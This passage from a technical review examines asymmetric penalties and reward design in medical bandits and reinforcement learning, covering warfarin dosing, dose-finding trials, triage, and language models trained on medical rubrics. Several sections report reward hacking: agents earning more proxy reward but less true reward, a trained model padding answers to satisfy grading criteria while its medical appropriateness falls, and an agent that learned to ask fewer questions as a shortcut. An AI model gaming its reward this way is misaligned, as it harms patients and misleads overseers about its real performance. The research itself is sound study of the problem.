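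Vats justifies the larger penalty for underdosing on the grounds that warfarin is meant to prevent clots, and suggests that future work should base the rewards more firmly on physiology. Data on how often each kind of harm occurs would also help. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) gives rates from four large trials of patients with an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation). The groups taking warfarin had 3.1 to 3.6 major bleeds and 0.8 to 1.7 strokes caused by a blockage per 100 patient-years. These rates aren't enough to set the penalties, because a stroke may be worse than a typical major bleed and not every event results from a wrong dose. But they show that the drug's purpose alone is a weak reason for penalising underdoses more.

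### The rewards in later warfarin work

Later researchers have mostly kept the plain reward for a right or wrong dose class. *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) gives 1 for a right class and 0 for a wrong one on the same 5,528 patients, to study which patient features matter most for dosing. Brunskill and colleagues use the same reward on a cleaned set of 5,650 patients. Their method, which selects the cases it learns from, often needed 5,000 fewer samples than the alternatives to reach similar regret.

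Huang and colleagues also use rewards of 1 and 0, but their learner studies records of past dosing instead of experimenting on patients. They simulated records from three sources: random dosing, the clinical formula, and a formula that includes genes. With each set of records, the learner was right for 62% to 63% of new patients, only one or two percentage points better than the roughly 61% that Vats and Xiao found for the fixed dose.

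Huang and colleagues then tested whether such records are enough to estimate how good a new dosing rule is. For one rule that was right for 62.4% of patients, one common estimation method gave an estimate of 33.1%, although two others came within one percentage point. A hospital using its own records to evaluate a penalty for two-level errors would find this estimation harder, because so few patients have such errors.

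Some recent work takes the size of an error into account. *Catching a Moving Subspace* uses a deviation-based reward, under which its new algorithm had 67.3% less regret than LinUCB. Both learners faced the same reward, so the figure reflects better dosing. *Exploiting Concavity Information in Gaussian Process Contextual Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses an artificial dosing problem in which the reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal dose, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty. This reward, too, treats overdoses and underdoses alike.

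Petch and colleagues studied a longer problem, in which doctors adjust the dose after each blood test. The test gives the international normalised ratio (INR), which is higher when blood takes longer to clot, and the target for these patients is 2 to 3. The researchers trained a reinforcement learning program on 22,502 patients from three trials and evaluated it on 5,730 from a fourth. The program received a reward of 1 for each day a patient's INR was in the target range and 0 for each day it was outside. It therefore received the same reward for a day at an INR of 3.1, a day at 9 and a day below 2.

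The program learned to recommend large dose changes, particularly increases. When the INR was below 1.5, it recommended changing the dose by more than 20% in 63% of cases, while doctors had raised it by that much in 36%. When the INR was above 3.5, it recommended a change that large in only 20% of cases. The researchers compared the program with a simple set of rules written by clinicians, which never changed the dose by more than 15%.

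Petch and colleagues compared clinics by how closely their doctors' dosing had matched what the program would have done. The program didn't choose any patient's dose. For each 10% increase in agreement with the program, patients spent 6.78 percentage points more time in the target range and had 11% fewer serious events. For the simple rules, the figures were 6.10 points and 10%. Better care in general could have produced this pattern, so the researchers also looked at patients at the same clinics who took a different drug, dabigatran, and found no clear association. But the serious events combine strokes and other clots with major bleeding, so the result can't show whether the program's aggressive dose increases prevented clots while causing more bleeds.

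### How far a dose overshoots

Augustin, Lambert and colleagues (2023) show in *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* that the severity of an overdose matters as well as its frequency. For a simulated trial, they used a detailed model of blood clotting to create 1,000 virtual patients and treated them for 19 days with each of three dosing methods, aiming for an INR of 2.5.

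| Method | In range on the last day | Above range at some point | Highest INR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on patient features | 47.0% | 67.1% | 7.99 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 65.8% | 65.1% | 29.03 |
| Model of the drug's action in the body | 75.1% | 95.9% | 4.91 |

The third method had the most patients go above the range and reinforcement learning had the fewest, but reinforcement learning had the higher peak INR of the two. The third method overshot in almost everyone, but never by very much.

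Augustin and colleagues attribute the extreme cases to the reinforcement learner's training, which included too few very high INRs for it to learn how to respond to them. For one type of patient, it recommended raising the daily dose to 5 mg once the INR reached 4.3, when it should have cut the dose. The delay in warfarin's effect, which can last up to 10 days, made the problem worse because the learner modelled each INR as depending only on the previous day's INR and dose. A larger penalty for high INRs would probably not have fixed this on its own. The learner also needed more training on such cases, which is possible in a simulation but not on patients.

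A Chinese study of reinforcement learning after heart valve surgery measured overdosing separately. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* (Dryden, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes its results for 1,260 test patients. With the learned policy, 99.5% of patients never had an INR above 3.0, compared with 83.1% with clinicians' dosing. The policy also had 81.1% of patients leaving hospital with an INR between 1.8 and 2.5, compared with 49.7% for clinicians. Together, these results show that the policy didn't avoid overdoses just by giving everyone too little.

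*Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of 14 studies from 2022 to 2025, found that only three reported any safety outcome and that none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding. The review also cites a rise from 47.5% to 61.1% in the share of patients whose INR was in range after hospitals began using machine learning tools. Dryden and colleagues report the same percentages from their own hospital, where 61.1% was 11 of 18 patients.

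Small or weak tests may also make the field's results look better than they are. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* notes that warfarin studies with less rigorous evaluation tend to report better accuracy. The lowest published average error, about 0.77 mg a week, comes from a test on 64 patients, while linear regression tested properly on more than 1,000 patients averages 10 to 11 mg.

### An experiment that would isolate reshaping

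Dividing every entry in Vats's table by 0.75 gives a penalty of 1 for a one-level error, as in the standard table, 2 for a two-level overdose, and 4 for a two-level underdose. This is Xiao's table with the penalty for a two-level underdose doubled. LinUCB's exploration bonus doesn't shrink with the rewards, so running Vats's original table with an $\alpha$ of 1 is the same as running the rescaled table with an $\alpha$ of about 1.33. Vats therefore changed three things at once: two-level errors had larger penalties than one-level errors, two-level underdoses had larger penalties than two-level overdoses, and the learner explored more relative to the size of a one-level penalty.

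A better experiment would keep the one-level penalty at 1 and compare four training rewards.

| Training reward | One-level error | Two-level overdose | Two-level underdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Graded | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Underdose worse | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Overdose worse | −1 | −4 | −2 |

Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of penalising larger errors more heavily, and comparing the second row with the third or fourth would show the effect of asymmetry. If the asymmetry works as intended, the last two rewards should shift the errors in opposite directions, which random noise is unlikely to do consistently.

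Researchers would tune $\alpha$ separately for each reward, using patients excluded from the main comparison. Otherwise, a reward could perform best only because the default amount of exploration suited it. They would also choose one measure of harm before starting, preferably from clinical evidence on bleeds and clots, and use it both to tune $\alpha$ and to score every learner. Each learner would see the same patients in the same orders.

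A fifth learner would train on the standard reward and apply the penalties only when choosing a dose, as Elkan recommends. If it did as well as the learners with reshaped rewards, the designer could account for dangerous errors without changing the training reward.

The results should include the full table of doses needed against doses given, so that readers can apply their own penalties. Only about 20 two-level underdoses are expected among the 5,528 patients, so reshuffling the same people would not be enough to show that a difference would hold in other patients. Bastani and Bayati repeated their analysis on random samples drawn with replacement, which vary the patients as well as their order. They warn that this can make the results look too certain, because the same person may appear several times in a sample. Drawing a different half of the patients for each run, without replacement,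 would avoid the repeats but leave only about 10 of these underdoses in each run.

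## Measured trade-offs in simulated dose-finding trials and in triage

Unlike the warfarin papers that reshaped the reward, studies of simulated drug trials and emergency triage count both the errors that the larger penalties were meant to reduce and the errors in the opposite direction. Some also vary only the penalty, which shows roughly how much is lost for each dangerous error prevented.

### What an early dose-finding trial is for

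*On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) treats the search for the maximum tolerated dose in a phase I cancer trial as a bandit problem. The arms are 3 to 10 dose levels, and the target risk of a dose-limiting toxicity is usually between 20% and 35%. Researchers can't test every dose on a large group, because the high doses would harm people and the low ones would probably not treat them. They want to find the right dose and give it to as many participants as possible. They typically have only about 30 to 50 patients, according to *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026).

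The best arm is the dose with a risk closest to the target, not the one with the best average outcome. If the reward only subtracted a point for each toxicity, the learner would keep every patient on the lowest dose. The designer therefore has to reward finding the right dose as well, and decide how many toxicities that is worth.

Caution also reduces the information a trial gathers. In Lee's simulated trials the dose can rise only by a limited amount at a time and can never fall, so a design that raises it too slowly may run out of patients before it reaches the target. The asymmetric penalty in escalation with overdose control applies to one dose at a time and does not account for this risk. Lee defines a separate loss for the whole trial, which combines the number of toxicities, the number of patients dosed above the maximum and the error in the final recommendation.

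### A penalty for each toxicity

Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained the same program with and without a penalty for toxicity. Each simulated trial had 4, 6, 8 or 10 dose levels and up to six patients per level. After every three patients, the program moved one dose down, stayed or moved one dose up. Moving down from the lowest dose ended the trial with no dose recommended. If the trial ran to the end, a fixed statistical rule picked the final dose, so the training reward affected only the doses given along the way. The reward was

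$$R = \pm 1 - 0.05\,D,$$

where $D$ is the number of toxicities. The first term is +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Concluding that no dose is safe counts as right when that is true.

This is multi-step reinforcement learning rather than a pure bandit problem, because each dose limits which dose can come next and most of the reward arrives at the end.

The ranges below cover results at two learning rates (training step sizes), each averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. Yuan tested the trained programs on 5,000 new scenarios and compared them with four conventional designs.

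| | Penalty of 0.05 | No penalty | Conventional designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 56–57% | 60–61% | 59–60% |
| Toxicities per trial | 6.5–7.0 | 9.1–9.8 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Patients given an unsafe dose | 18–19% | 32–36% | 27–29% |
| Patients given the right dose | 32% | 35–38% | 38–39% |
| Wrongful early stops | 2.1–3.5% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–0.8% |

The penalty prevented two or three toxicities per trial and lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points. Under the program's reward, turning a wrong answer into a right one gains 2 points, as much as preventing 40 toxicities. The penalty prevented about 96 toxicities for each right answer lost at the faster learning rate and about 56 at the slower one. Both figures are above 40, so the exchange was a net gain under that reward.

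The exchange may or may not be good for patients, because a wrong dose goes on to larger trials, where it could do more or less harm than 40 toxicities. Yuan recommends setting the penalty from an explicit statement of how much safety is worth, instead of choosing whichever value gives the highest total reward.

Total reward is a poor guide here because it subtracts 0.05 for each toxicity, which favours the penalised program. That program scored −0.13 to −0.14, against −0.16 to −0.18 for the conventional designs. Without the subtraction, the conventional designs score higher, at 0.24 to 0.26 against about 0.20.

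The rise in wrongful early stops also follows from the reward. Stopping when a safe dose exists scores the same as recommending a wrong dose, but it prevents further toxicities. If continuing would cause four more toxicities on average, the toxicity penalty would lower the expected reward by 0.2 points, so continuing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. Without the toxicity penalty, any increase would be enough.

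The same penalty also had different effects in trials of different sizes. As the number of dose levels grew, the penalised program became more cautious relative to the conventional designs, and with 8 or 10 levels it was less accurate than they were. This may be partly because the trials with more levels also had more patients. If a quarter of patients have a toxicity, the penalties add up to 0.3 in a trial of 24 patients and 0.75 in a trial of 60, while the reward for the final answer is the same in both.

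Better training on the penalised reward seems to push the program further in the same direction. In a smaller comparison with three seeds, Yuan used four times as many simulated trials in each training step. The penalised program's total reward rose from −0.132 to −0.110. Toxicities fell from 6.6 to 5.8 per trial, but accuracy also fell, from 56.3% to 55.1%, and wrongful stops rose from 2.6% to 4.4%. At the faster learning rate in the main experiment, accuracy varied by chance from about 54% to 58% between seeds, a range as wide as the average effect of the penalty.

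The unpenalised program was about as accurate as the conventional designs but caused roughly one more toxicity per trial. Unlike Yuan's program, the conventional designs have rules for abandoning toxic doses. The penalty discourages toxicity but does not guarantee any limit on it.

Designs without reinforcement learning show a similar trade-off. Wheeler and colleagues compared escalation with overdose control at a fixed 3-to-1 penalty on overdoses with versions that gradually relax the penalty to 1-to-1. They simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten patterns of toxicity. With six dose levels, the fixed penalty gave slightly fewer toxicities and fewer overdoses. But in eight of the ten patterns it put the smallest share of patients on the right dose, and its final recommendations were generally less accurate. In the other two patterns, where the lowest dose was the right one,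 it put more patients on the right dose than any other version. The drawbacks of a heavier penalty therefore depend on how toxic the drug is, which nobody knows when setting the penalty.

### Weighing benefit against safety

Later trials also measure how well each dose works, so the designer has to weigh benefit against harm. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, do this with Thompson sampling, a bandit method that explores by drawing random numbers. For each arm, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the arm's average reward. When a patient arrives, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm that few patients have tried has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets another try. (Aziz and colleagues adapt the method to phase I trials by picking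 the dose whose drawn risk of toxicity is closest to the target.)

Kanrar and colleagues run one sampler for efficacy and another for safety, where a higher safety score means less harm. For each dose they combine the two draws into

$$w \times \text{efficacy} + (1-w) \times \text{safety},$$

and give the dose with the highest total. They simulated 1,000 trials of 200 participants with $w = 0.5$, a placebo and three doses. The high dose was the most effective on average but also the least safe, with an average safety score of 1.4 against 1.9 for the medium dose and 2 for the placebo.

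The efficacy-only learner had the lowest efficacy regret but higher safety regret than random assignment, which gives the high dose to only a quarter of participants. The combined learner had the lowest safety regret but higher efficacy regret than the efficacy-only learner.

The two learners had similar regret on the combined score. Because that score is the average of efficacy and safety, the combined learner's gain in safety was roughly equal to its loss in efficacy. A designer who weights the two equally has little reason to prefer either learner, while one who cares more about safety should prefer the combined learner.

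Kanrar and colleagues also replayed a real trial of a drug for alopecia areata, a hair-loss disease. They repeatedly resampled its 654 participants and used a statistical model to predict each participant's results at doses they had not received. They measured safety by the change in a white blood cell count. The table gives the average scores and the equal-weight totals calculated from them.

| | Placebo | Dose 1 (lowest) | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 (highest) |
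|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | −0.52 | −0.63 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Safety | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.30 |
| Equal weights | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The efficacy-only learner favoured dose 5. The combined learner gave dose 5 to fewer people and slightly favoured doses 3 and 4. Dose 3 was later approved for sale, which makes equal weights look like a good choice.

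But the result is sensitive to the weight. On these averages, dose 3 is best only when $w$ is between about 0.41 and 0.59, with dose 5 best above that range and the placebo best below it. Kanrar and colleagues suggest a high $w$ for cancer drugs and a low one for skin conditions, where patients are less willing to accept serious side effects. Alopecia is treated by dermatologists, and a $w$ of 0.4 would have made the placebo the best arm on average. The weight also means little until the designer has put both outcomes on a common scale. Kanrar and colleagues recommend rescaling each outcome by the range expected to contain most results, so the choice of range affects the trade-off as much as $w$ does.

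When the differences between doses were small, the combined learner's simulated trials stopped four or five participants later on average than trials with random assignment, but three or four participants earlier than the efficacy-only learner's trials.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Triage staff in an emergency department decide how urgently each patient needs care. Rating a patient as less urgent than she is (under-triage) can delay treatment she needs quickly, while over-triage mostly uses up staff and beds. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict one of five urgency levels from vital signs, other basic details and the patient's main complaint. The penalty for an error is the number of levels by which the prediction is off, multiplied by a weight that is larger for under-triage.

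This is supervised learning, not a bandit problem. The training data includes the correct urgency level for every patient, so the model never has to explore. But the penalties have the same structure as an asymmetric penalty table for doses, and Qiang and colleagues measured what happens as the ratio between the penalties grows. They used two sets of hospital records, MIMIC-IV-ED (418,100 visits) and MC-MED. F1 here measures accuracy, giving each urgency level equal weight however rare it is.

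| Under-/over-triage penalty ratio | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, MIMIC-IV-ED | 13.0% | 10.8% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Over-triage, MIMIC-IV-ED | 12.6% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 18.5% |
| F1, MIMIC-IV-ED | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.742 | 0.734 |
| Under-triage, MC-MED | 14.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 9.4% |
| Over-triage, MC-MED | 13.9% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| F1, MC-MED | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.709 |

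As in the dose-finding trials, the penalised error falls and the opposite error rises. Each point of under-triage removed also adds more over-triage as the penalty ratio increases. On MIMIC-IV-ED, it adds about 0.7 points when the ratio goes from 1 to 2, and about 2.1 when it goes from 3 to 5. The figures for MC-MED are 0.6 and 1.9. This is expected, because a larger penalty also changes the rating of patients who are probably not urgent.

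Qiang and colleagues consider a ratio of 3 a practical compromise, but their figures suggest that a designer who thinks under-triage is three times as bad as over-triage should train with a higher ratio. If each under-triaged patient counts as 3 and each over-triaged patient as 1, the model trained with a ratio of 3 scores 43.9 per 100 patients on MIMIC-IV-ED, and the model trained with a ratio of 5 scores 42.5 (lower is better). On MC-MED, the scores are 49.9 and 48.0. This calculation is approximate because it ignores how many levels each error missed by. The higher ratio probably does better because the penalty is one of several terms in the training objective, and the main term treats errors in both directions alike. The effective ratio may therefore be lower than the one the designer sets.

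The model's lower rate of under-triage seems to come almost entirely from the asymmetric penalty. In the table, the model under-triages 9.6% of patients on MIMIC-IV-ED when the penalty ratio is 3. With equal penalties it under-triages 13.0%, almost the same as the 13.1% for a simpler model that combines the same information. The new design did make the model more accurate overall.

### Telling a language model the penalty

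A designer can also state the penalty in words. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked language models whether patients in written case descriptions needed emergency care, and told them how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. The ratios ran from 1:100 to 100:1. If a missed emergency is $k$ times as bad, referring a patient is the better choice when the probability $p$ of an emergency satisfies $kp > 1 - p$, or

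$$p > \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

At 10:1, a model should refer anyone with more than a 1-in-11 chance of an emergency. The researchers asked each model for that probability in a separate query to work out which ratio its decisions implied.

Most models referred more patients when told that missed emergencies were worse, and fewer when told the opposite. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and some smaller models that answered without reasoning hardly changed.

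The same trade-off appears across chatbots even when nobody states a penalty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots that under-triaged fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Of 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent.

In one apparent exception, Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and it caught about 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This was possible because its usual decisions were worse than its own probability estimates allowed, and the instruction seems to have brought its decisions closer to those estimates. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on the same model, had caught only 48% of emergencies while referring about 10% of other patients. A fixed cut-off on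 GPT-5-mini's estimates would have caught more at the same rate of unnecessary referrals.

That result rests on 64 emergencies, which came from only about four cases, each written in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. In a larger set with 640 cases classed as emergencies, the same instructions increased the number caught by about 30%, and unnecessary referrals rose slightly.

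## When the penalised reward is the wrong objective

Whether an asymmetric penalty improves or harms a learner depends on what the designer wanted. The warfarin patient discussed earlier has a 55% chance of needing a low dose, 25% a medium one and 20% a high one. For 100 such patients, a well-informed learner's results depend on the training reward as follows.

| Training reward | Dose given | Wrong doses | Total penalty under Vats's table |
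|---|---|---|---|
| 0/−1 | Low | 45 | 78.75 |
| Vats's table | Medium | 75 | 56.25 |

The penalty table distorts the objective for a designer who wants the fewest wrong doses, because using it means 30 fewer patients get the right dose. If the designer instead wants the least harm, and believes the table measures harm, the 0/−1 reward is the distortion, because using it adds 22.5 points of penalty, equal to 30 one-level errors.

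The penalty table can also lead to a worse policy by both designers' standards. Suppose the table penalises a two-level underdose four times as heavily as a one-level error, when it is really only twice as bad. If a one-level error counts as 1 unit of harm, the low dose does 65 units and the medium dose 75. The learner trained on the table still gives the medium dose, so its patients get more wrong doses and come to more harm than they would on the low dose. Reducing harm therefore justifies a penalty table only if its numbers are roughly right.

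### Every table sets an exchange rate

Vats's table penalises one two-level underdose as much as two two-level overdoses or four one-level errors. The standard table penalises all errors equally, which is also a choice about their relative importance, not a neutral default. Three doses allow six kinds of error, and the best dose depends on the five ratios between their penalties. The designer sets all five ratios by choosing a table, even without considering them.

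The rates are harder to see when a reward combines summary scores. Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite triage programs and kept the versions that scored best. The score was

$$0.85 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.15 \times \text{share of emergencies caught}.$$

There were 45 written cases, 15 at each of three urgency levels. A missed emergency lowers accuracy by 1/45 and the share in the second term by 1/15, which together lower the score by about 0.029. Any other error lowers it by about 0.019. A missed emergency therefore counts as about one and a half ordinary errors, which is less than one might expect from a formula meant to reflect the danger of missing one.

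For a larger benchmark built from hospital records, they used different weights and gave partial credit for rating a patient one level too urgent. In the balanced samples they used to score programs, missing a patient at the most urgent level lowered the score exactly twice as much as rating a patient one level too urgent. Neither rate appears in the formulas, so a clinician would have to calculate both before agreeing or disagreeing with them.

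### What the clinical record says about warfarin

Doctors have counted bleeds and clots among warfarin patients for decades, so one can at least compare a penalty table with those counts. The counts come from studies that group patients' time by INR, for which the usual target is 2 to 3.

Oake, Jennings and colleagues, in *Anticoagulation intensity and outcomes among patients prescribed oral anticoagulant therapy*, pooled 19 studies with about 80,700 patients. Patients had 1.4 serious bleeds and 2.6 clots per 100 patient-years when their INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, was in the target range of 2 to 3. The clot rate rose to 9.0 when INR was below 2. The bleed rate rose to 3.7 when INR was between 3 and 5, and to 30.1 when it was above 5, where the clot rate was 6.6.

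If clots and bleeds are counted as equally bad, an INR below 2 adds 6.4 events per 100 patient-years, 2.8 times the 2.3 added by an INR of 3 to 5. An INR above 5 adds about 33. Too little warfarin is therefore worse than slightly too much, but less harmful than far too much.

Vats's table has nearly the opposite pattern. The penalties for one-level underdoses and overdoses are equal, and a two-level underdose has a larger penalty than a two-level overdose. The comparison is loose because an INR range is not a dose class. Still, a patient who needs less than 21 mg a week and gets more than 49 mg is taking more than twice the dose she needs, which could well push her INR above 5 if nobody corrects it.

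The ratio of 2.8 for moderate errors is quite uncertain. When Oake and colleagues analysed clots and bleeds together, the risk was 2.4 times the target-range risk at an INR below 2, and 1.8 times at an INR of 3 to 5. The added risks are therefore 1.4 and 0.8 times the target-range risk, a ratio of 1.75 to 1, and the difference between the two ranges could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

*Out-of-range INR values and outcomes among new warfarin patients* (Nelson, Wang and colleagues, 2014) followed 34,346 US veterans with an irregular heartbeat and found a far larger difference.

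| Events per 100 patient-years | INR below 2 | INR 2–3 | INR above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke caused by a clot | 10.3 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| Major bleeding | 4.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

If strokes and bleeds count equally, a low INR adds 12.0 to the target-range total and a high INR adds only 0.42, a ratio of nearly 29 to 1. The high-INR figure is small because the extra bleeds come with fewer strokes. Including the other clotting events that Nelson and colleagues recorded makes the high-INR total almost the same as the target-range total, so the ratio becomes meaningless.

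There are good reasons not to put 29 in a penalty table. Less warfarin should not cause more bleeding, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that doctors may have cut the dose after a bleed. They estimated the INR between tests by drawing a straight line from one result to the next, so they did not know its value on the day of the event. Their top category also puts an INR of 3.1 together with one of 9. Some of the team worked for Janssen, which sells a drug that competes with warfarin.

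Even if the rates were known exactly, someone would still have to decide how many ordinary bleeds equal one stroke, because few bleeds outside the skull cause death or lasting disability, whereas a bleed inside it is about as damaging as a stroke. The harm also depends on how long the error lasts. On the pooled figures, two weeks at an INR below 2 adds about one clot per 400 patients. If a clinic corrects high INRs within three days but leaves low ones uncorrected for two weeks, the right penalty for an underdose is nearly five times what it would be if the clinic corrected both within three days.

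### How a penalty can mislead

A penalty can be wrong because the designer based it on the wrong patients. In *Analysis of Anticoagulation Therapy and Anticoagulation-Related Outcomes Among Asian Patients*, the risk of bleeding after an aortic valve replacement was higher at an INR above 2.4 than at 2.0. *Optimal INR level for warfarin therapy after mechanical mitral valve replacement* puts the best range for Thai patients at 2.0 to 3.4. An INR of 3.2 is therefore too high for the first group but within range for the second. A learner that applied one group's penalties to the other would push some doses in the wrong direction.

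The size of a penalty is even easier to get wrong. A survey by Gross and colleagues found that physicians' estimates of the rate of brain bleeds caused by warfarin were more than ten times the published rates. Doctors who set penalties by intuition might therefore penalise overdoses far too heavily. Small samples are also a poor guide. In the Thai patients, clots were 29 times as frequent at an INR below 2, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 6 to 269.

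Designers can also count the frequency of an error twice, when the penalty should reflect only the harm of a single error. Suppose every wrong dose were equally harmful. If everyone in the warfarin data got a medium dose, 33% would be overdosed and 13% underdosed by Bastani and Bayati's count, so overdoses would cause about two and a half times as much harm in total. A designer who set the overdose penalty at 2.5 because of those totals would be counting frequency twice, since the learner's data would already contain about two and a half overdoses for every underdose.

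Totals from real clinics would tend to mislead in the other direction. *Quality of vitamin K antagonist control and outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients* reports that patients on warfarin and similar drugs more often have too little anticoagulation than too much. One patient's reward can also count the same harm twice. This happens if the penalty for an overdose already includes the chance of a bleed and the reward subtracts more points when she bleeds.

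A heavy penalty may also lead the learner to choose the same cautious action in every case. Sviridov and colleagues rejected any triage program with an accuracy below 50%, so that a program could not win by always answering "emergency". This was a precaution against badly chosen weights. With the weights they used, such a program would have scored only 0.43, while their 13 starting programs scored between 0.546 and 0.747. It would have beaten the best of them only if the weight on catching emergencies had been above about 52%, instead of 15%.

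The floor was not strict. One starting program was 52% accurate and caught 99% of emergencies, but it recognised only 7% of the patients who could safely look after themselves. In warfarin dosing, the cautious action is to give everyone a medium dose, which is right for more than half of patients and so would meet the same floor.

One program that Sviridov and colleagues later evolved on hospital records treated a missing blood pressure reading as zero. It rated 53.5% of new patients from those records exactly right, but when the researchers moved it to written cases from another source, it rated everyone as an emergency. This failure was unrelated to the weights.

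### Better averages, worse high-risk cases

Rare cases have little influence on an average even when each one carries a large penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model on simulated patients whose condition was hidden from it. The model could query one finding at a time before committing to an action. Its reward was the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

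On chest and abdominal pain, training on this reward raised the average from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered the average for high-risk patients from 0.160 to 0.098. The agent also asked fewer questions, 1.8 per patient instead of 2.5. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the drop in their average lowered the overall average by 0.002. A drop based on two cases is also weak evidence by itself.

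The same thing happened on medication refills, in a single training run with seven high-risk cases. The overall average rose from 0.318 to 0.431, while the high-risk average fell from 0.195 to 0.032. In a separate experiment, Murphy and Saenz deliberately gave a model too few high-risk examples to imitate. It averaged 0.337 over 200 test cases but −0.285 over the 14 high-risk ones.

On chest and abdominal pain, the best possible policy under the same reward asks about 3.9 questions, so the agent had learned a shortcut that was not optimal under its own reward. A larger penalty for missed emergencies might not have fixed this. An extra training reward for informative questions did help, raising the overall average to 0.313 and the high-risk average to 0.157, measured on the original reward.

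The extra reward was $\lambda$ times the drop in uncertainty about the patient's condition after each answer. Over a conversation, these drops add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the potential does not return to zero at the end, which Grześ's remedy requires it to do. The agent is therefore rewarded for being well informed even if the information could not change its decision. In a simulated task that balanced clots against bleeds, the largest $\lambda$ that Murphy and Saenz tried led the agent to ask 4.1 questions, while the best policy asks about 2.8. It also lowered the average from −0.022 to −0.091.

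*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied four simulated tasks, including blood glucose control. More capable agents often earned more training reward but less true reward, and the true reward sometimes dropped abruptly as capability increased. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) later described reward hacking as the breakdown of a correlation. The training reward tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour but stops doing so once a learner optimises the training reward. Penalties that fit the errors doctors usually make could fail in the same way when a learner starts making different ones.

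Training on a combined score doesn't always make a model worse on the dangerous cases. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for diagnostic accuracy, communication and clinical safety together. On 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the share whose risk it underrated fell from 30.5% to 12.9%. The agent also did not learn to end its questioning early. When psychiatrists played the patients, with no limit on length, it took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original model.

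### Language models trained on single answers

Training a language model on single answers is a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt in place of the patient and the whole answer as the arm. The model writes its answer piece by piece, but the reward comes only at the end and nobody replies in between, so the whole answer counts as one choice. The next prompt does not depend on that answer. Murphy and Saenz's agents are different, because each reply gives them new information before their next choice. Unlike in dosing, where a patient can take only one dose, the model can try several answers to the same prompt.

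In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained small language models on medical questions in this way, with eight answers per prompt. Another model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to measure how some changes affected the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all.

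Training raised the model's coverage score, which is based on criteria of the kind used in training, from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, based on separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

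The researchers then tried several changes to the training.

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |
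| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

One alternative set of weights did not help. Grouping the criteria did, because easy points could no longer make up for a missing decision in the same group. Answers could still earn easy points from other groups, and every trained version in the table remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The problem did not occur when a model was trained on writing tasks with a weighted sum, where appropriateness rose by 16 points.

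Rewards have fewer ways to offset a penalty in a dosing table, because each patient receives one dose and contributes one entry. Nothing else in her treatment can offset it, but many small improvements for other patients can outweigh a few severe errors.

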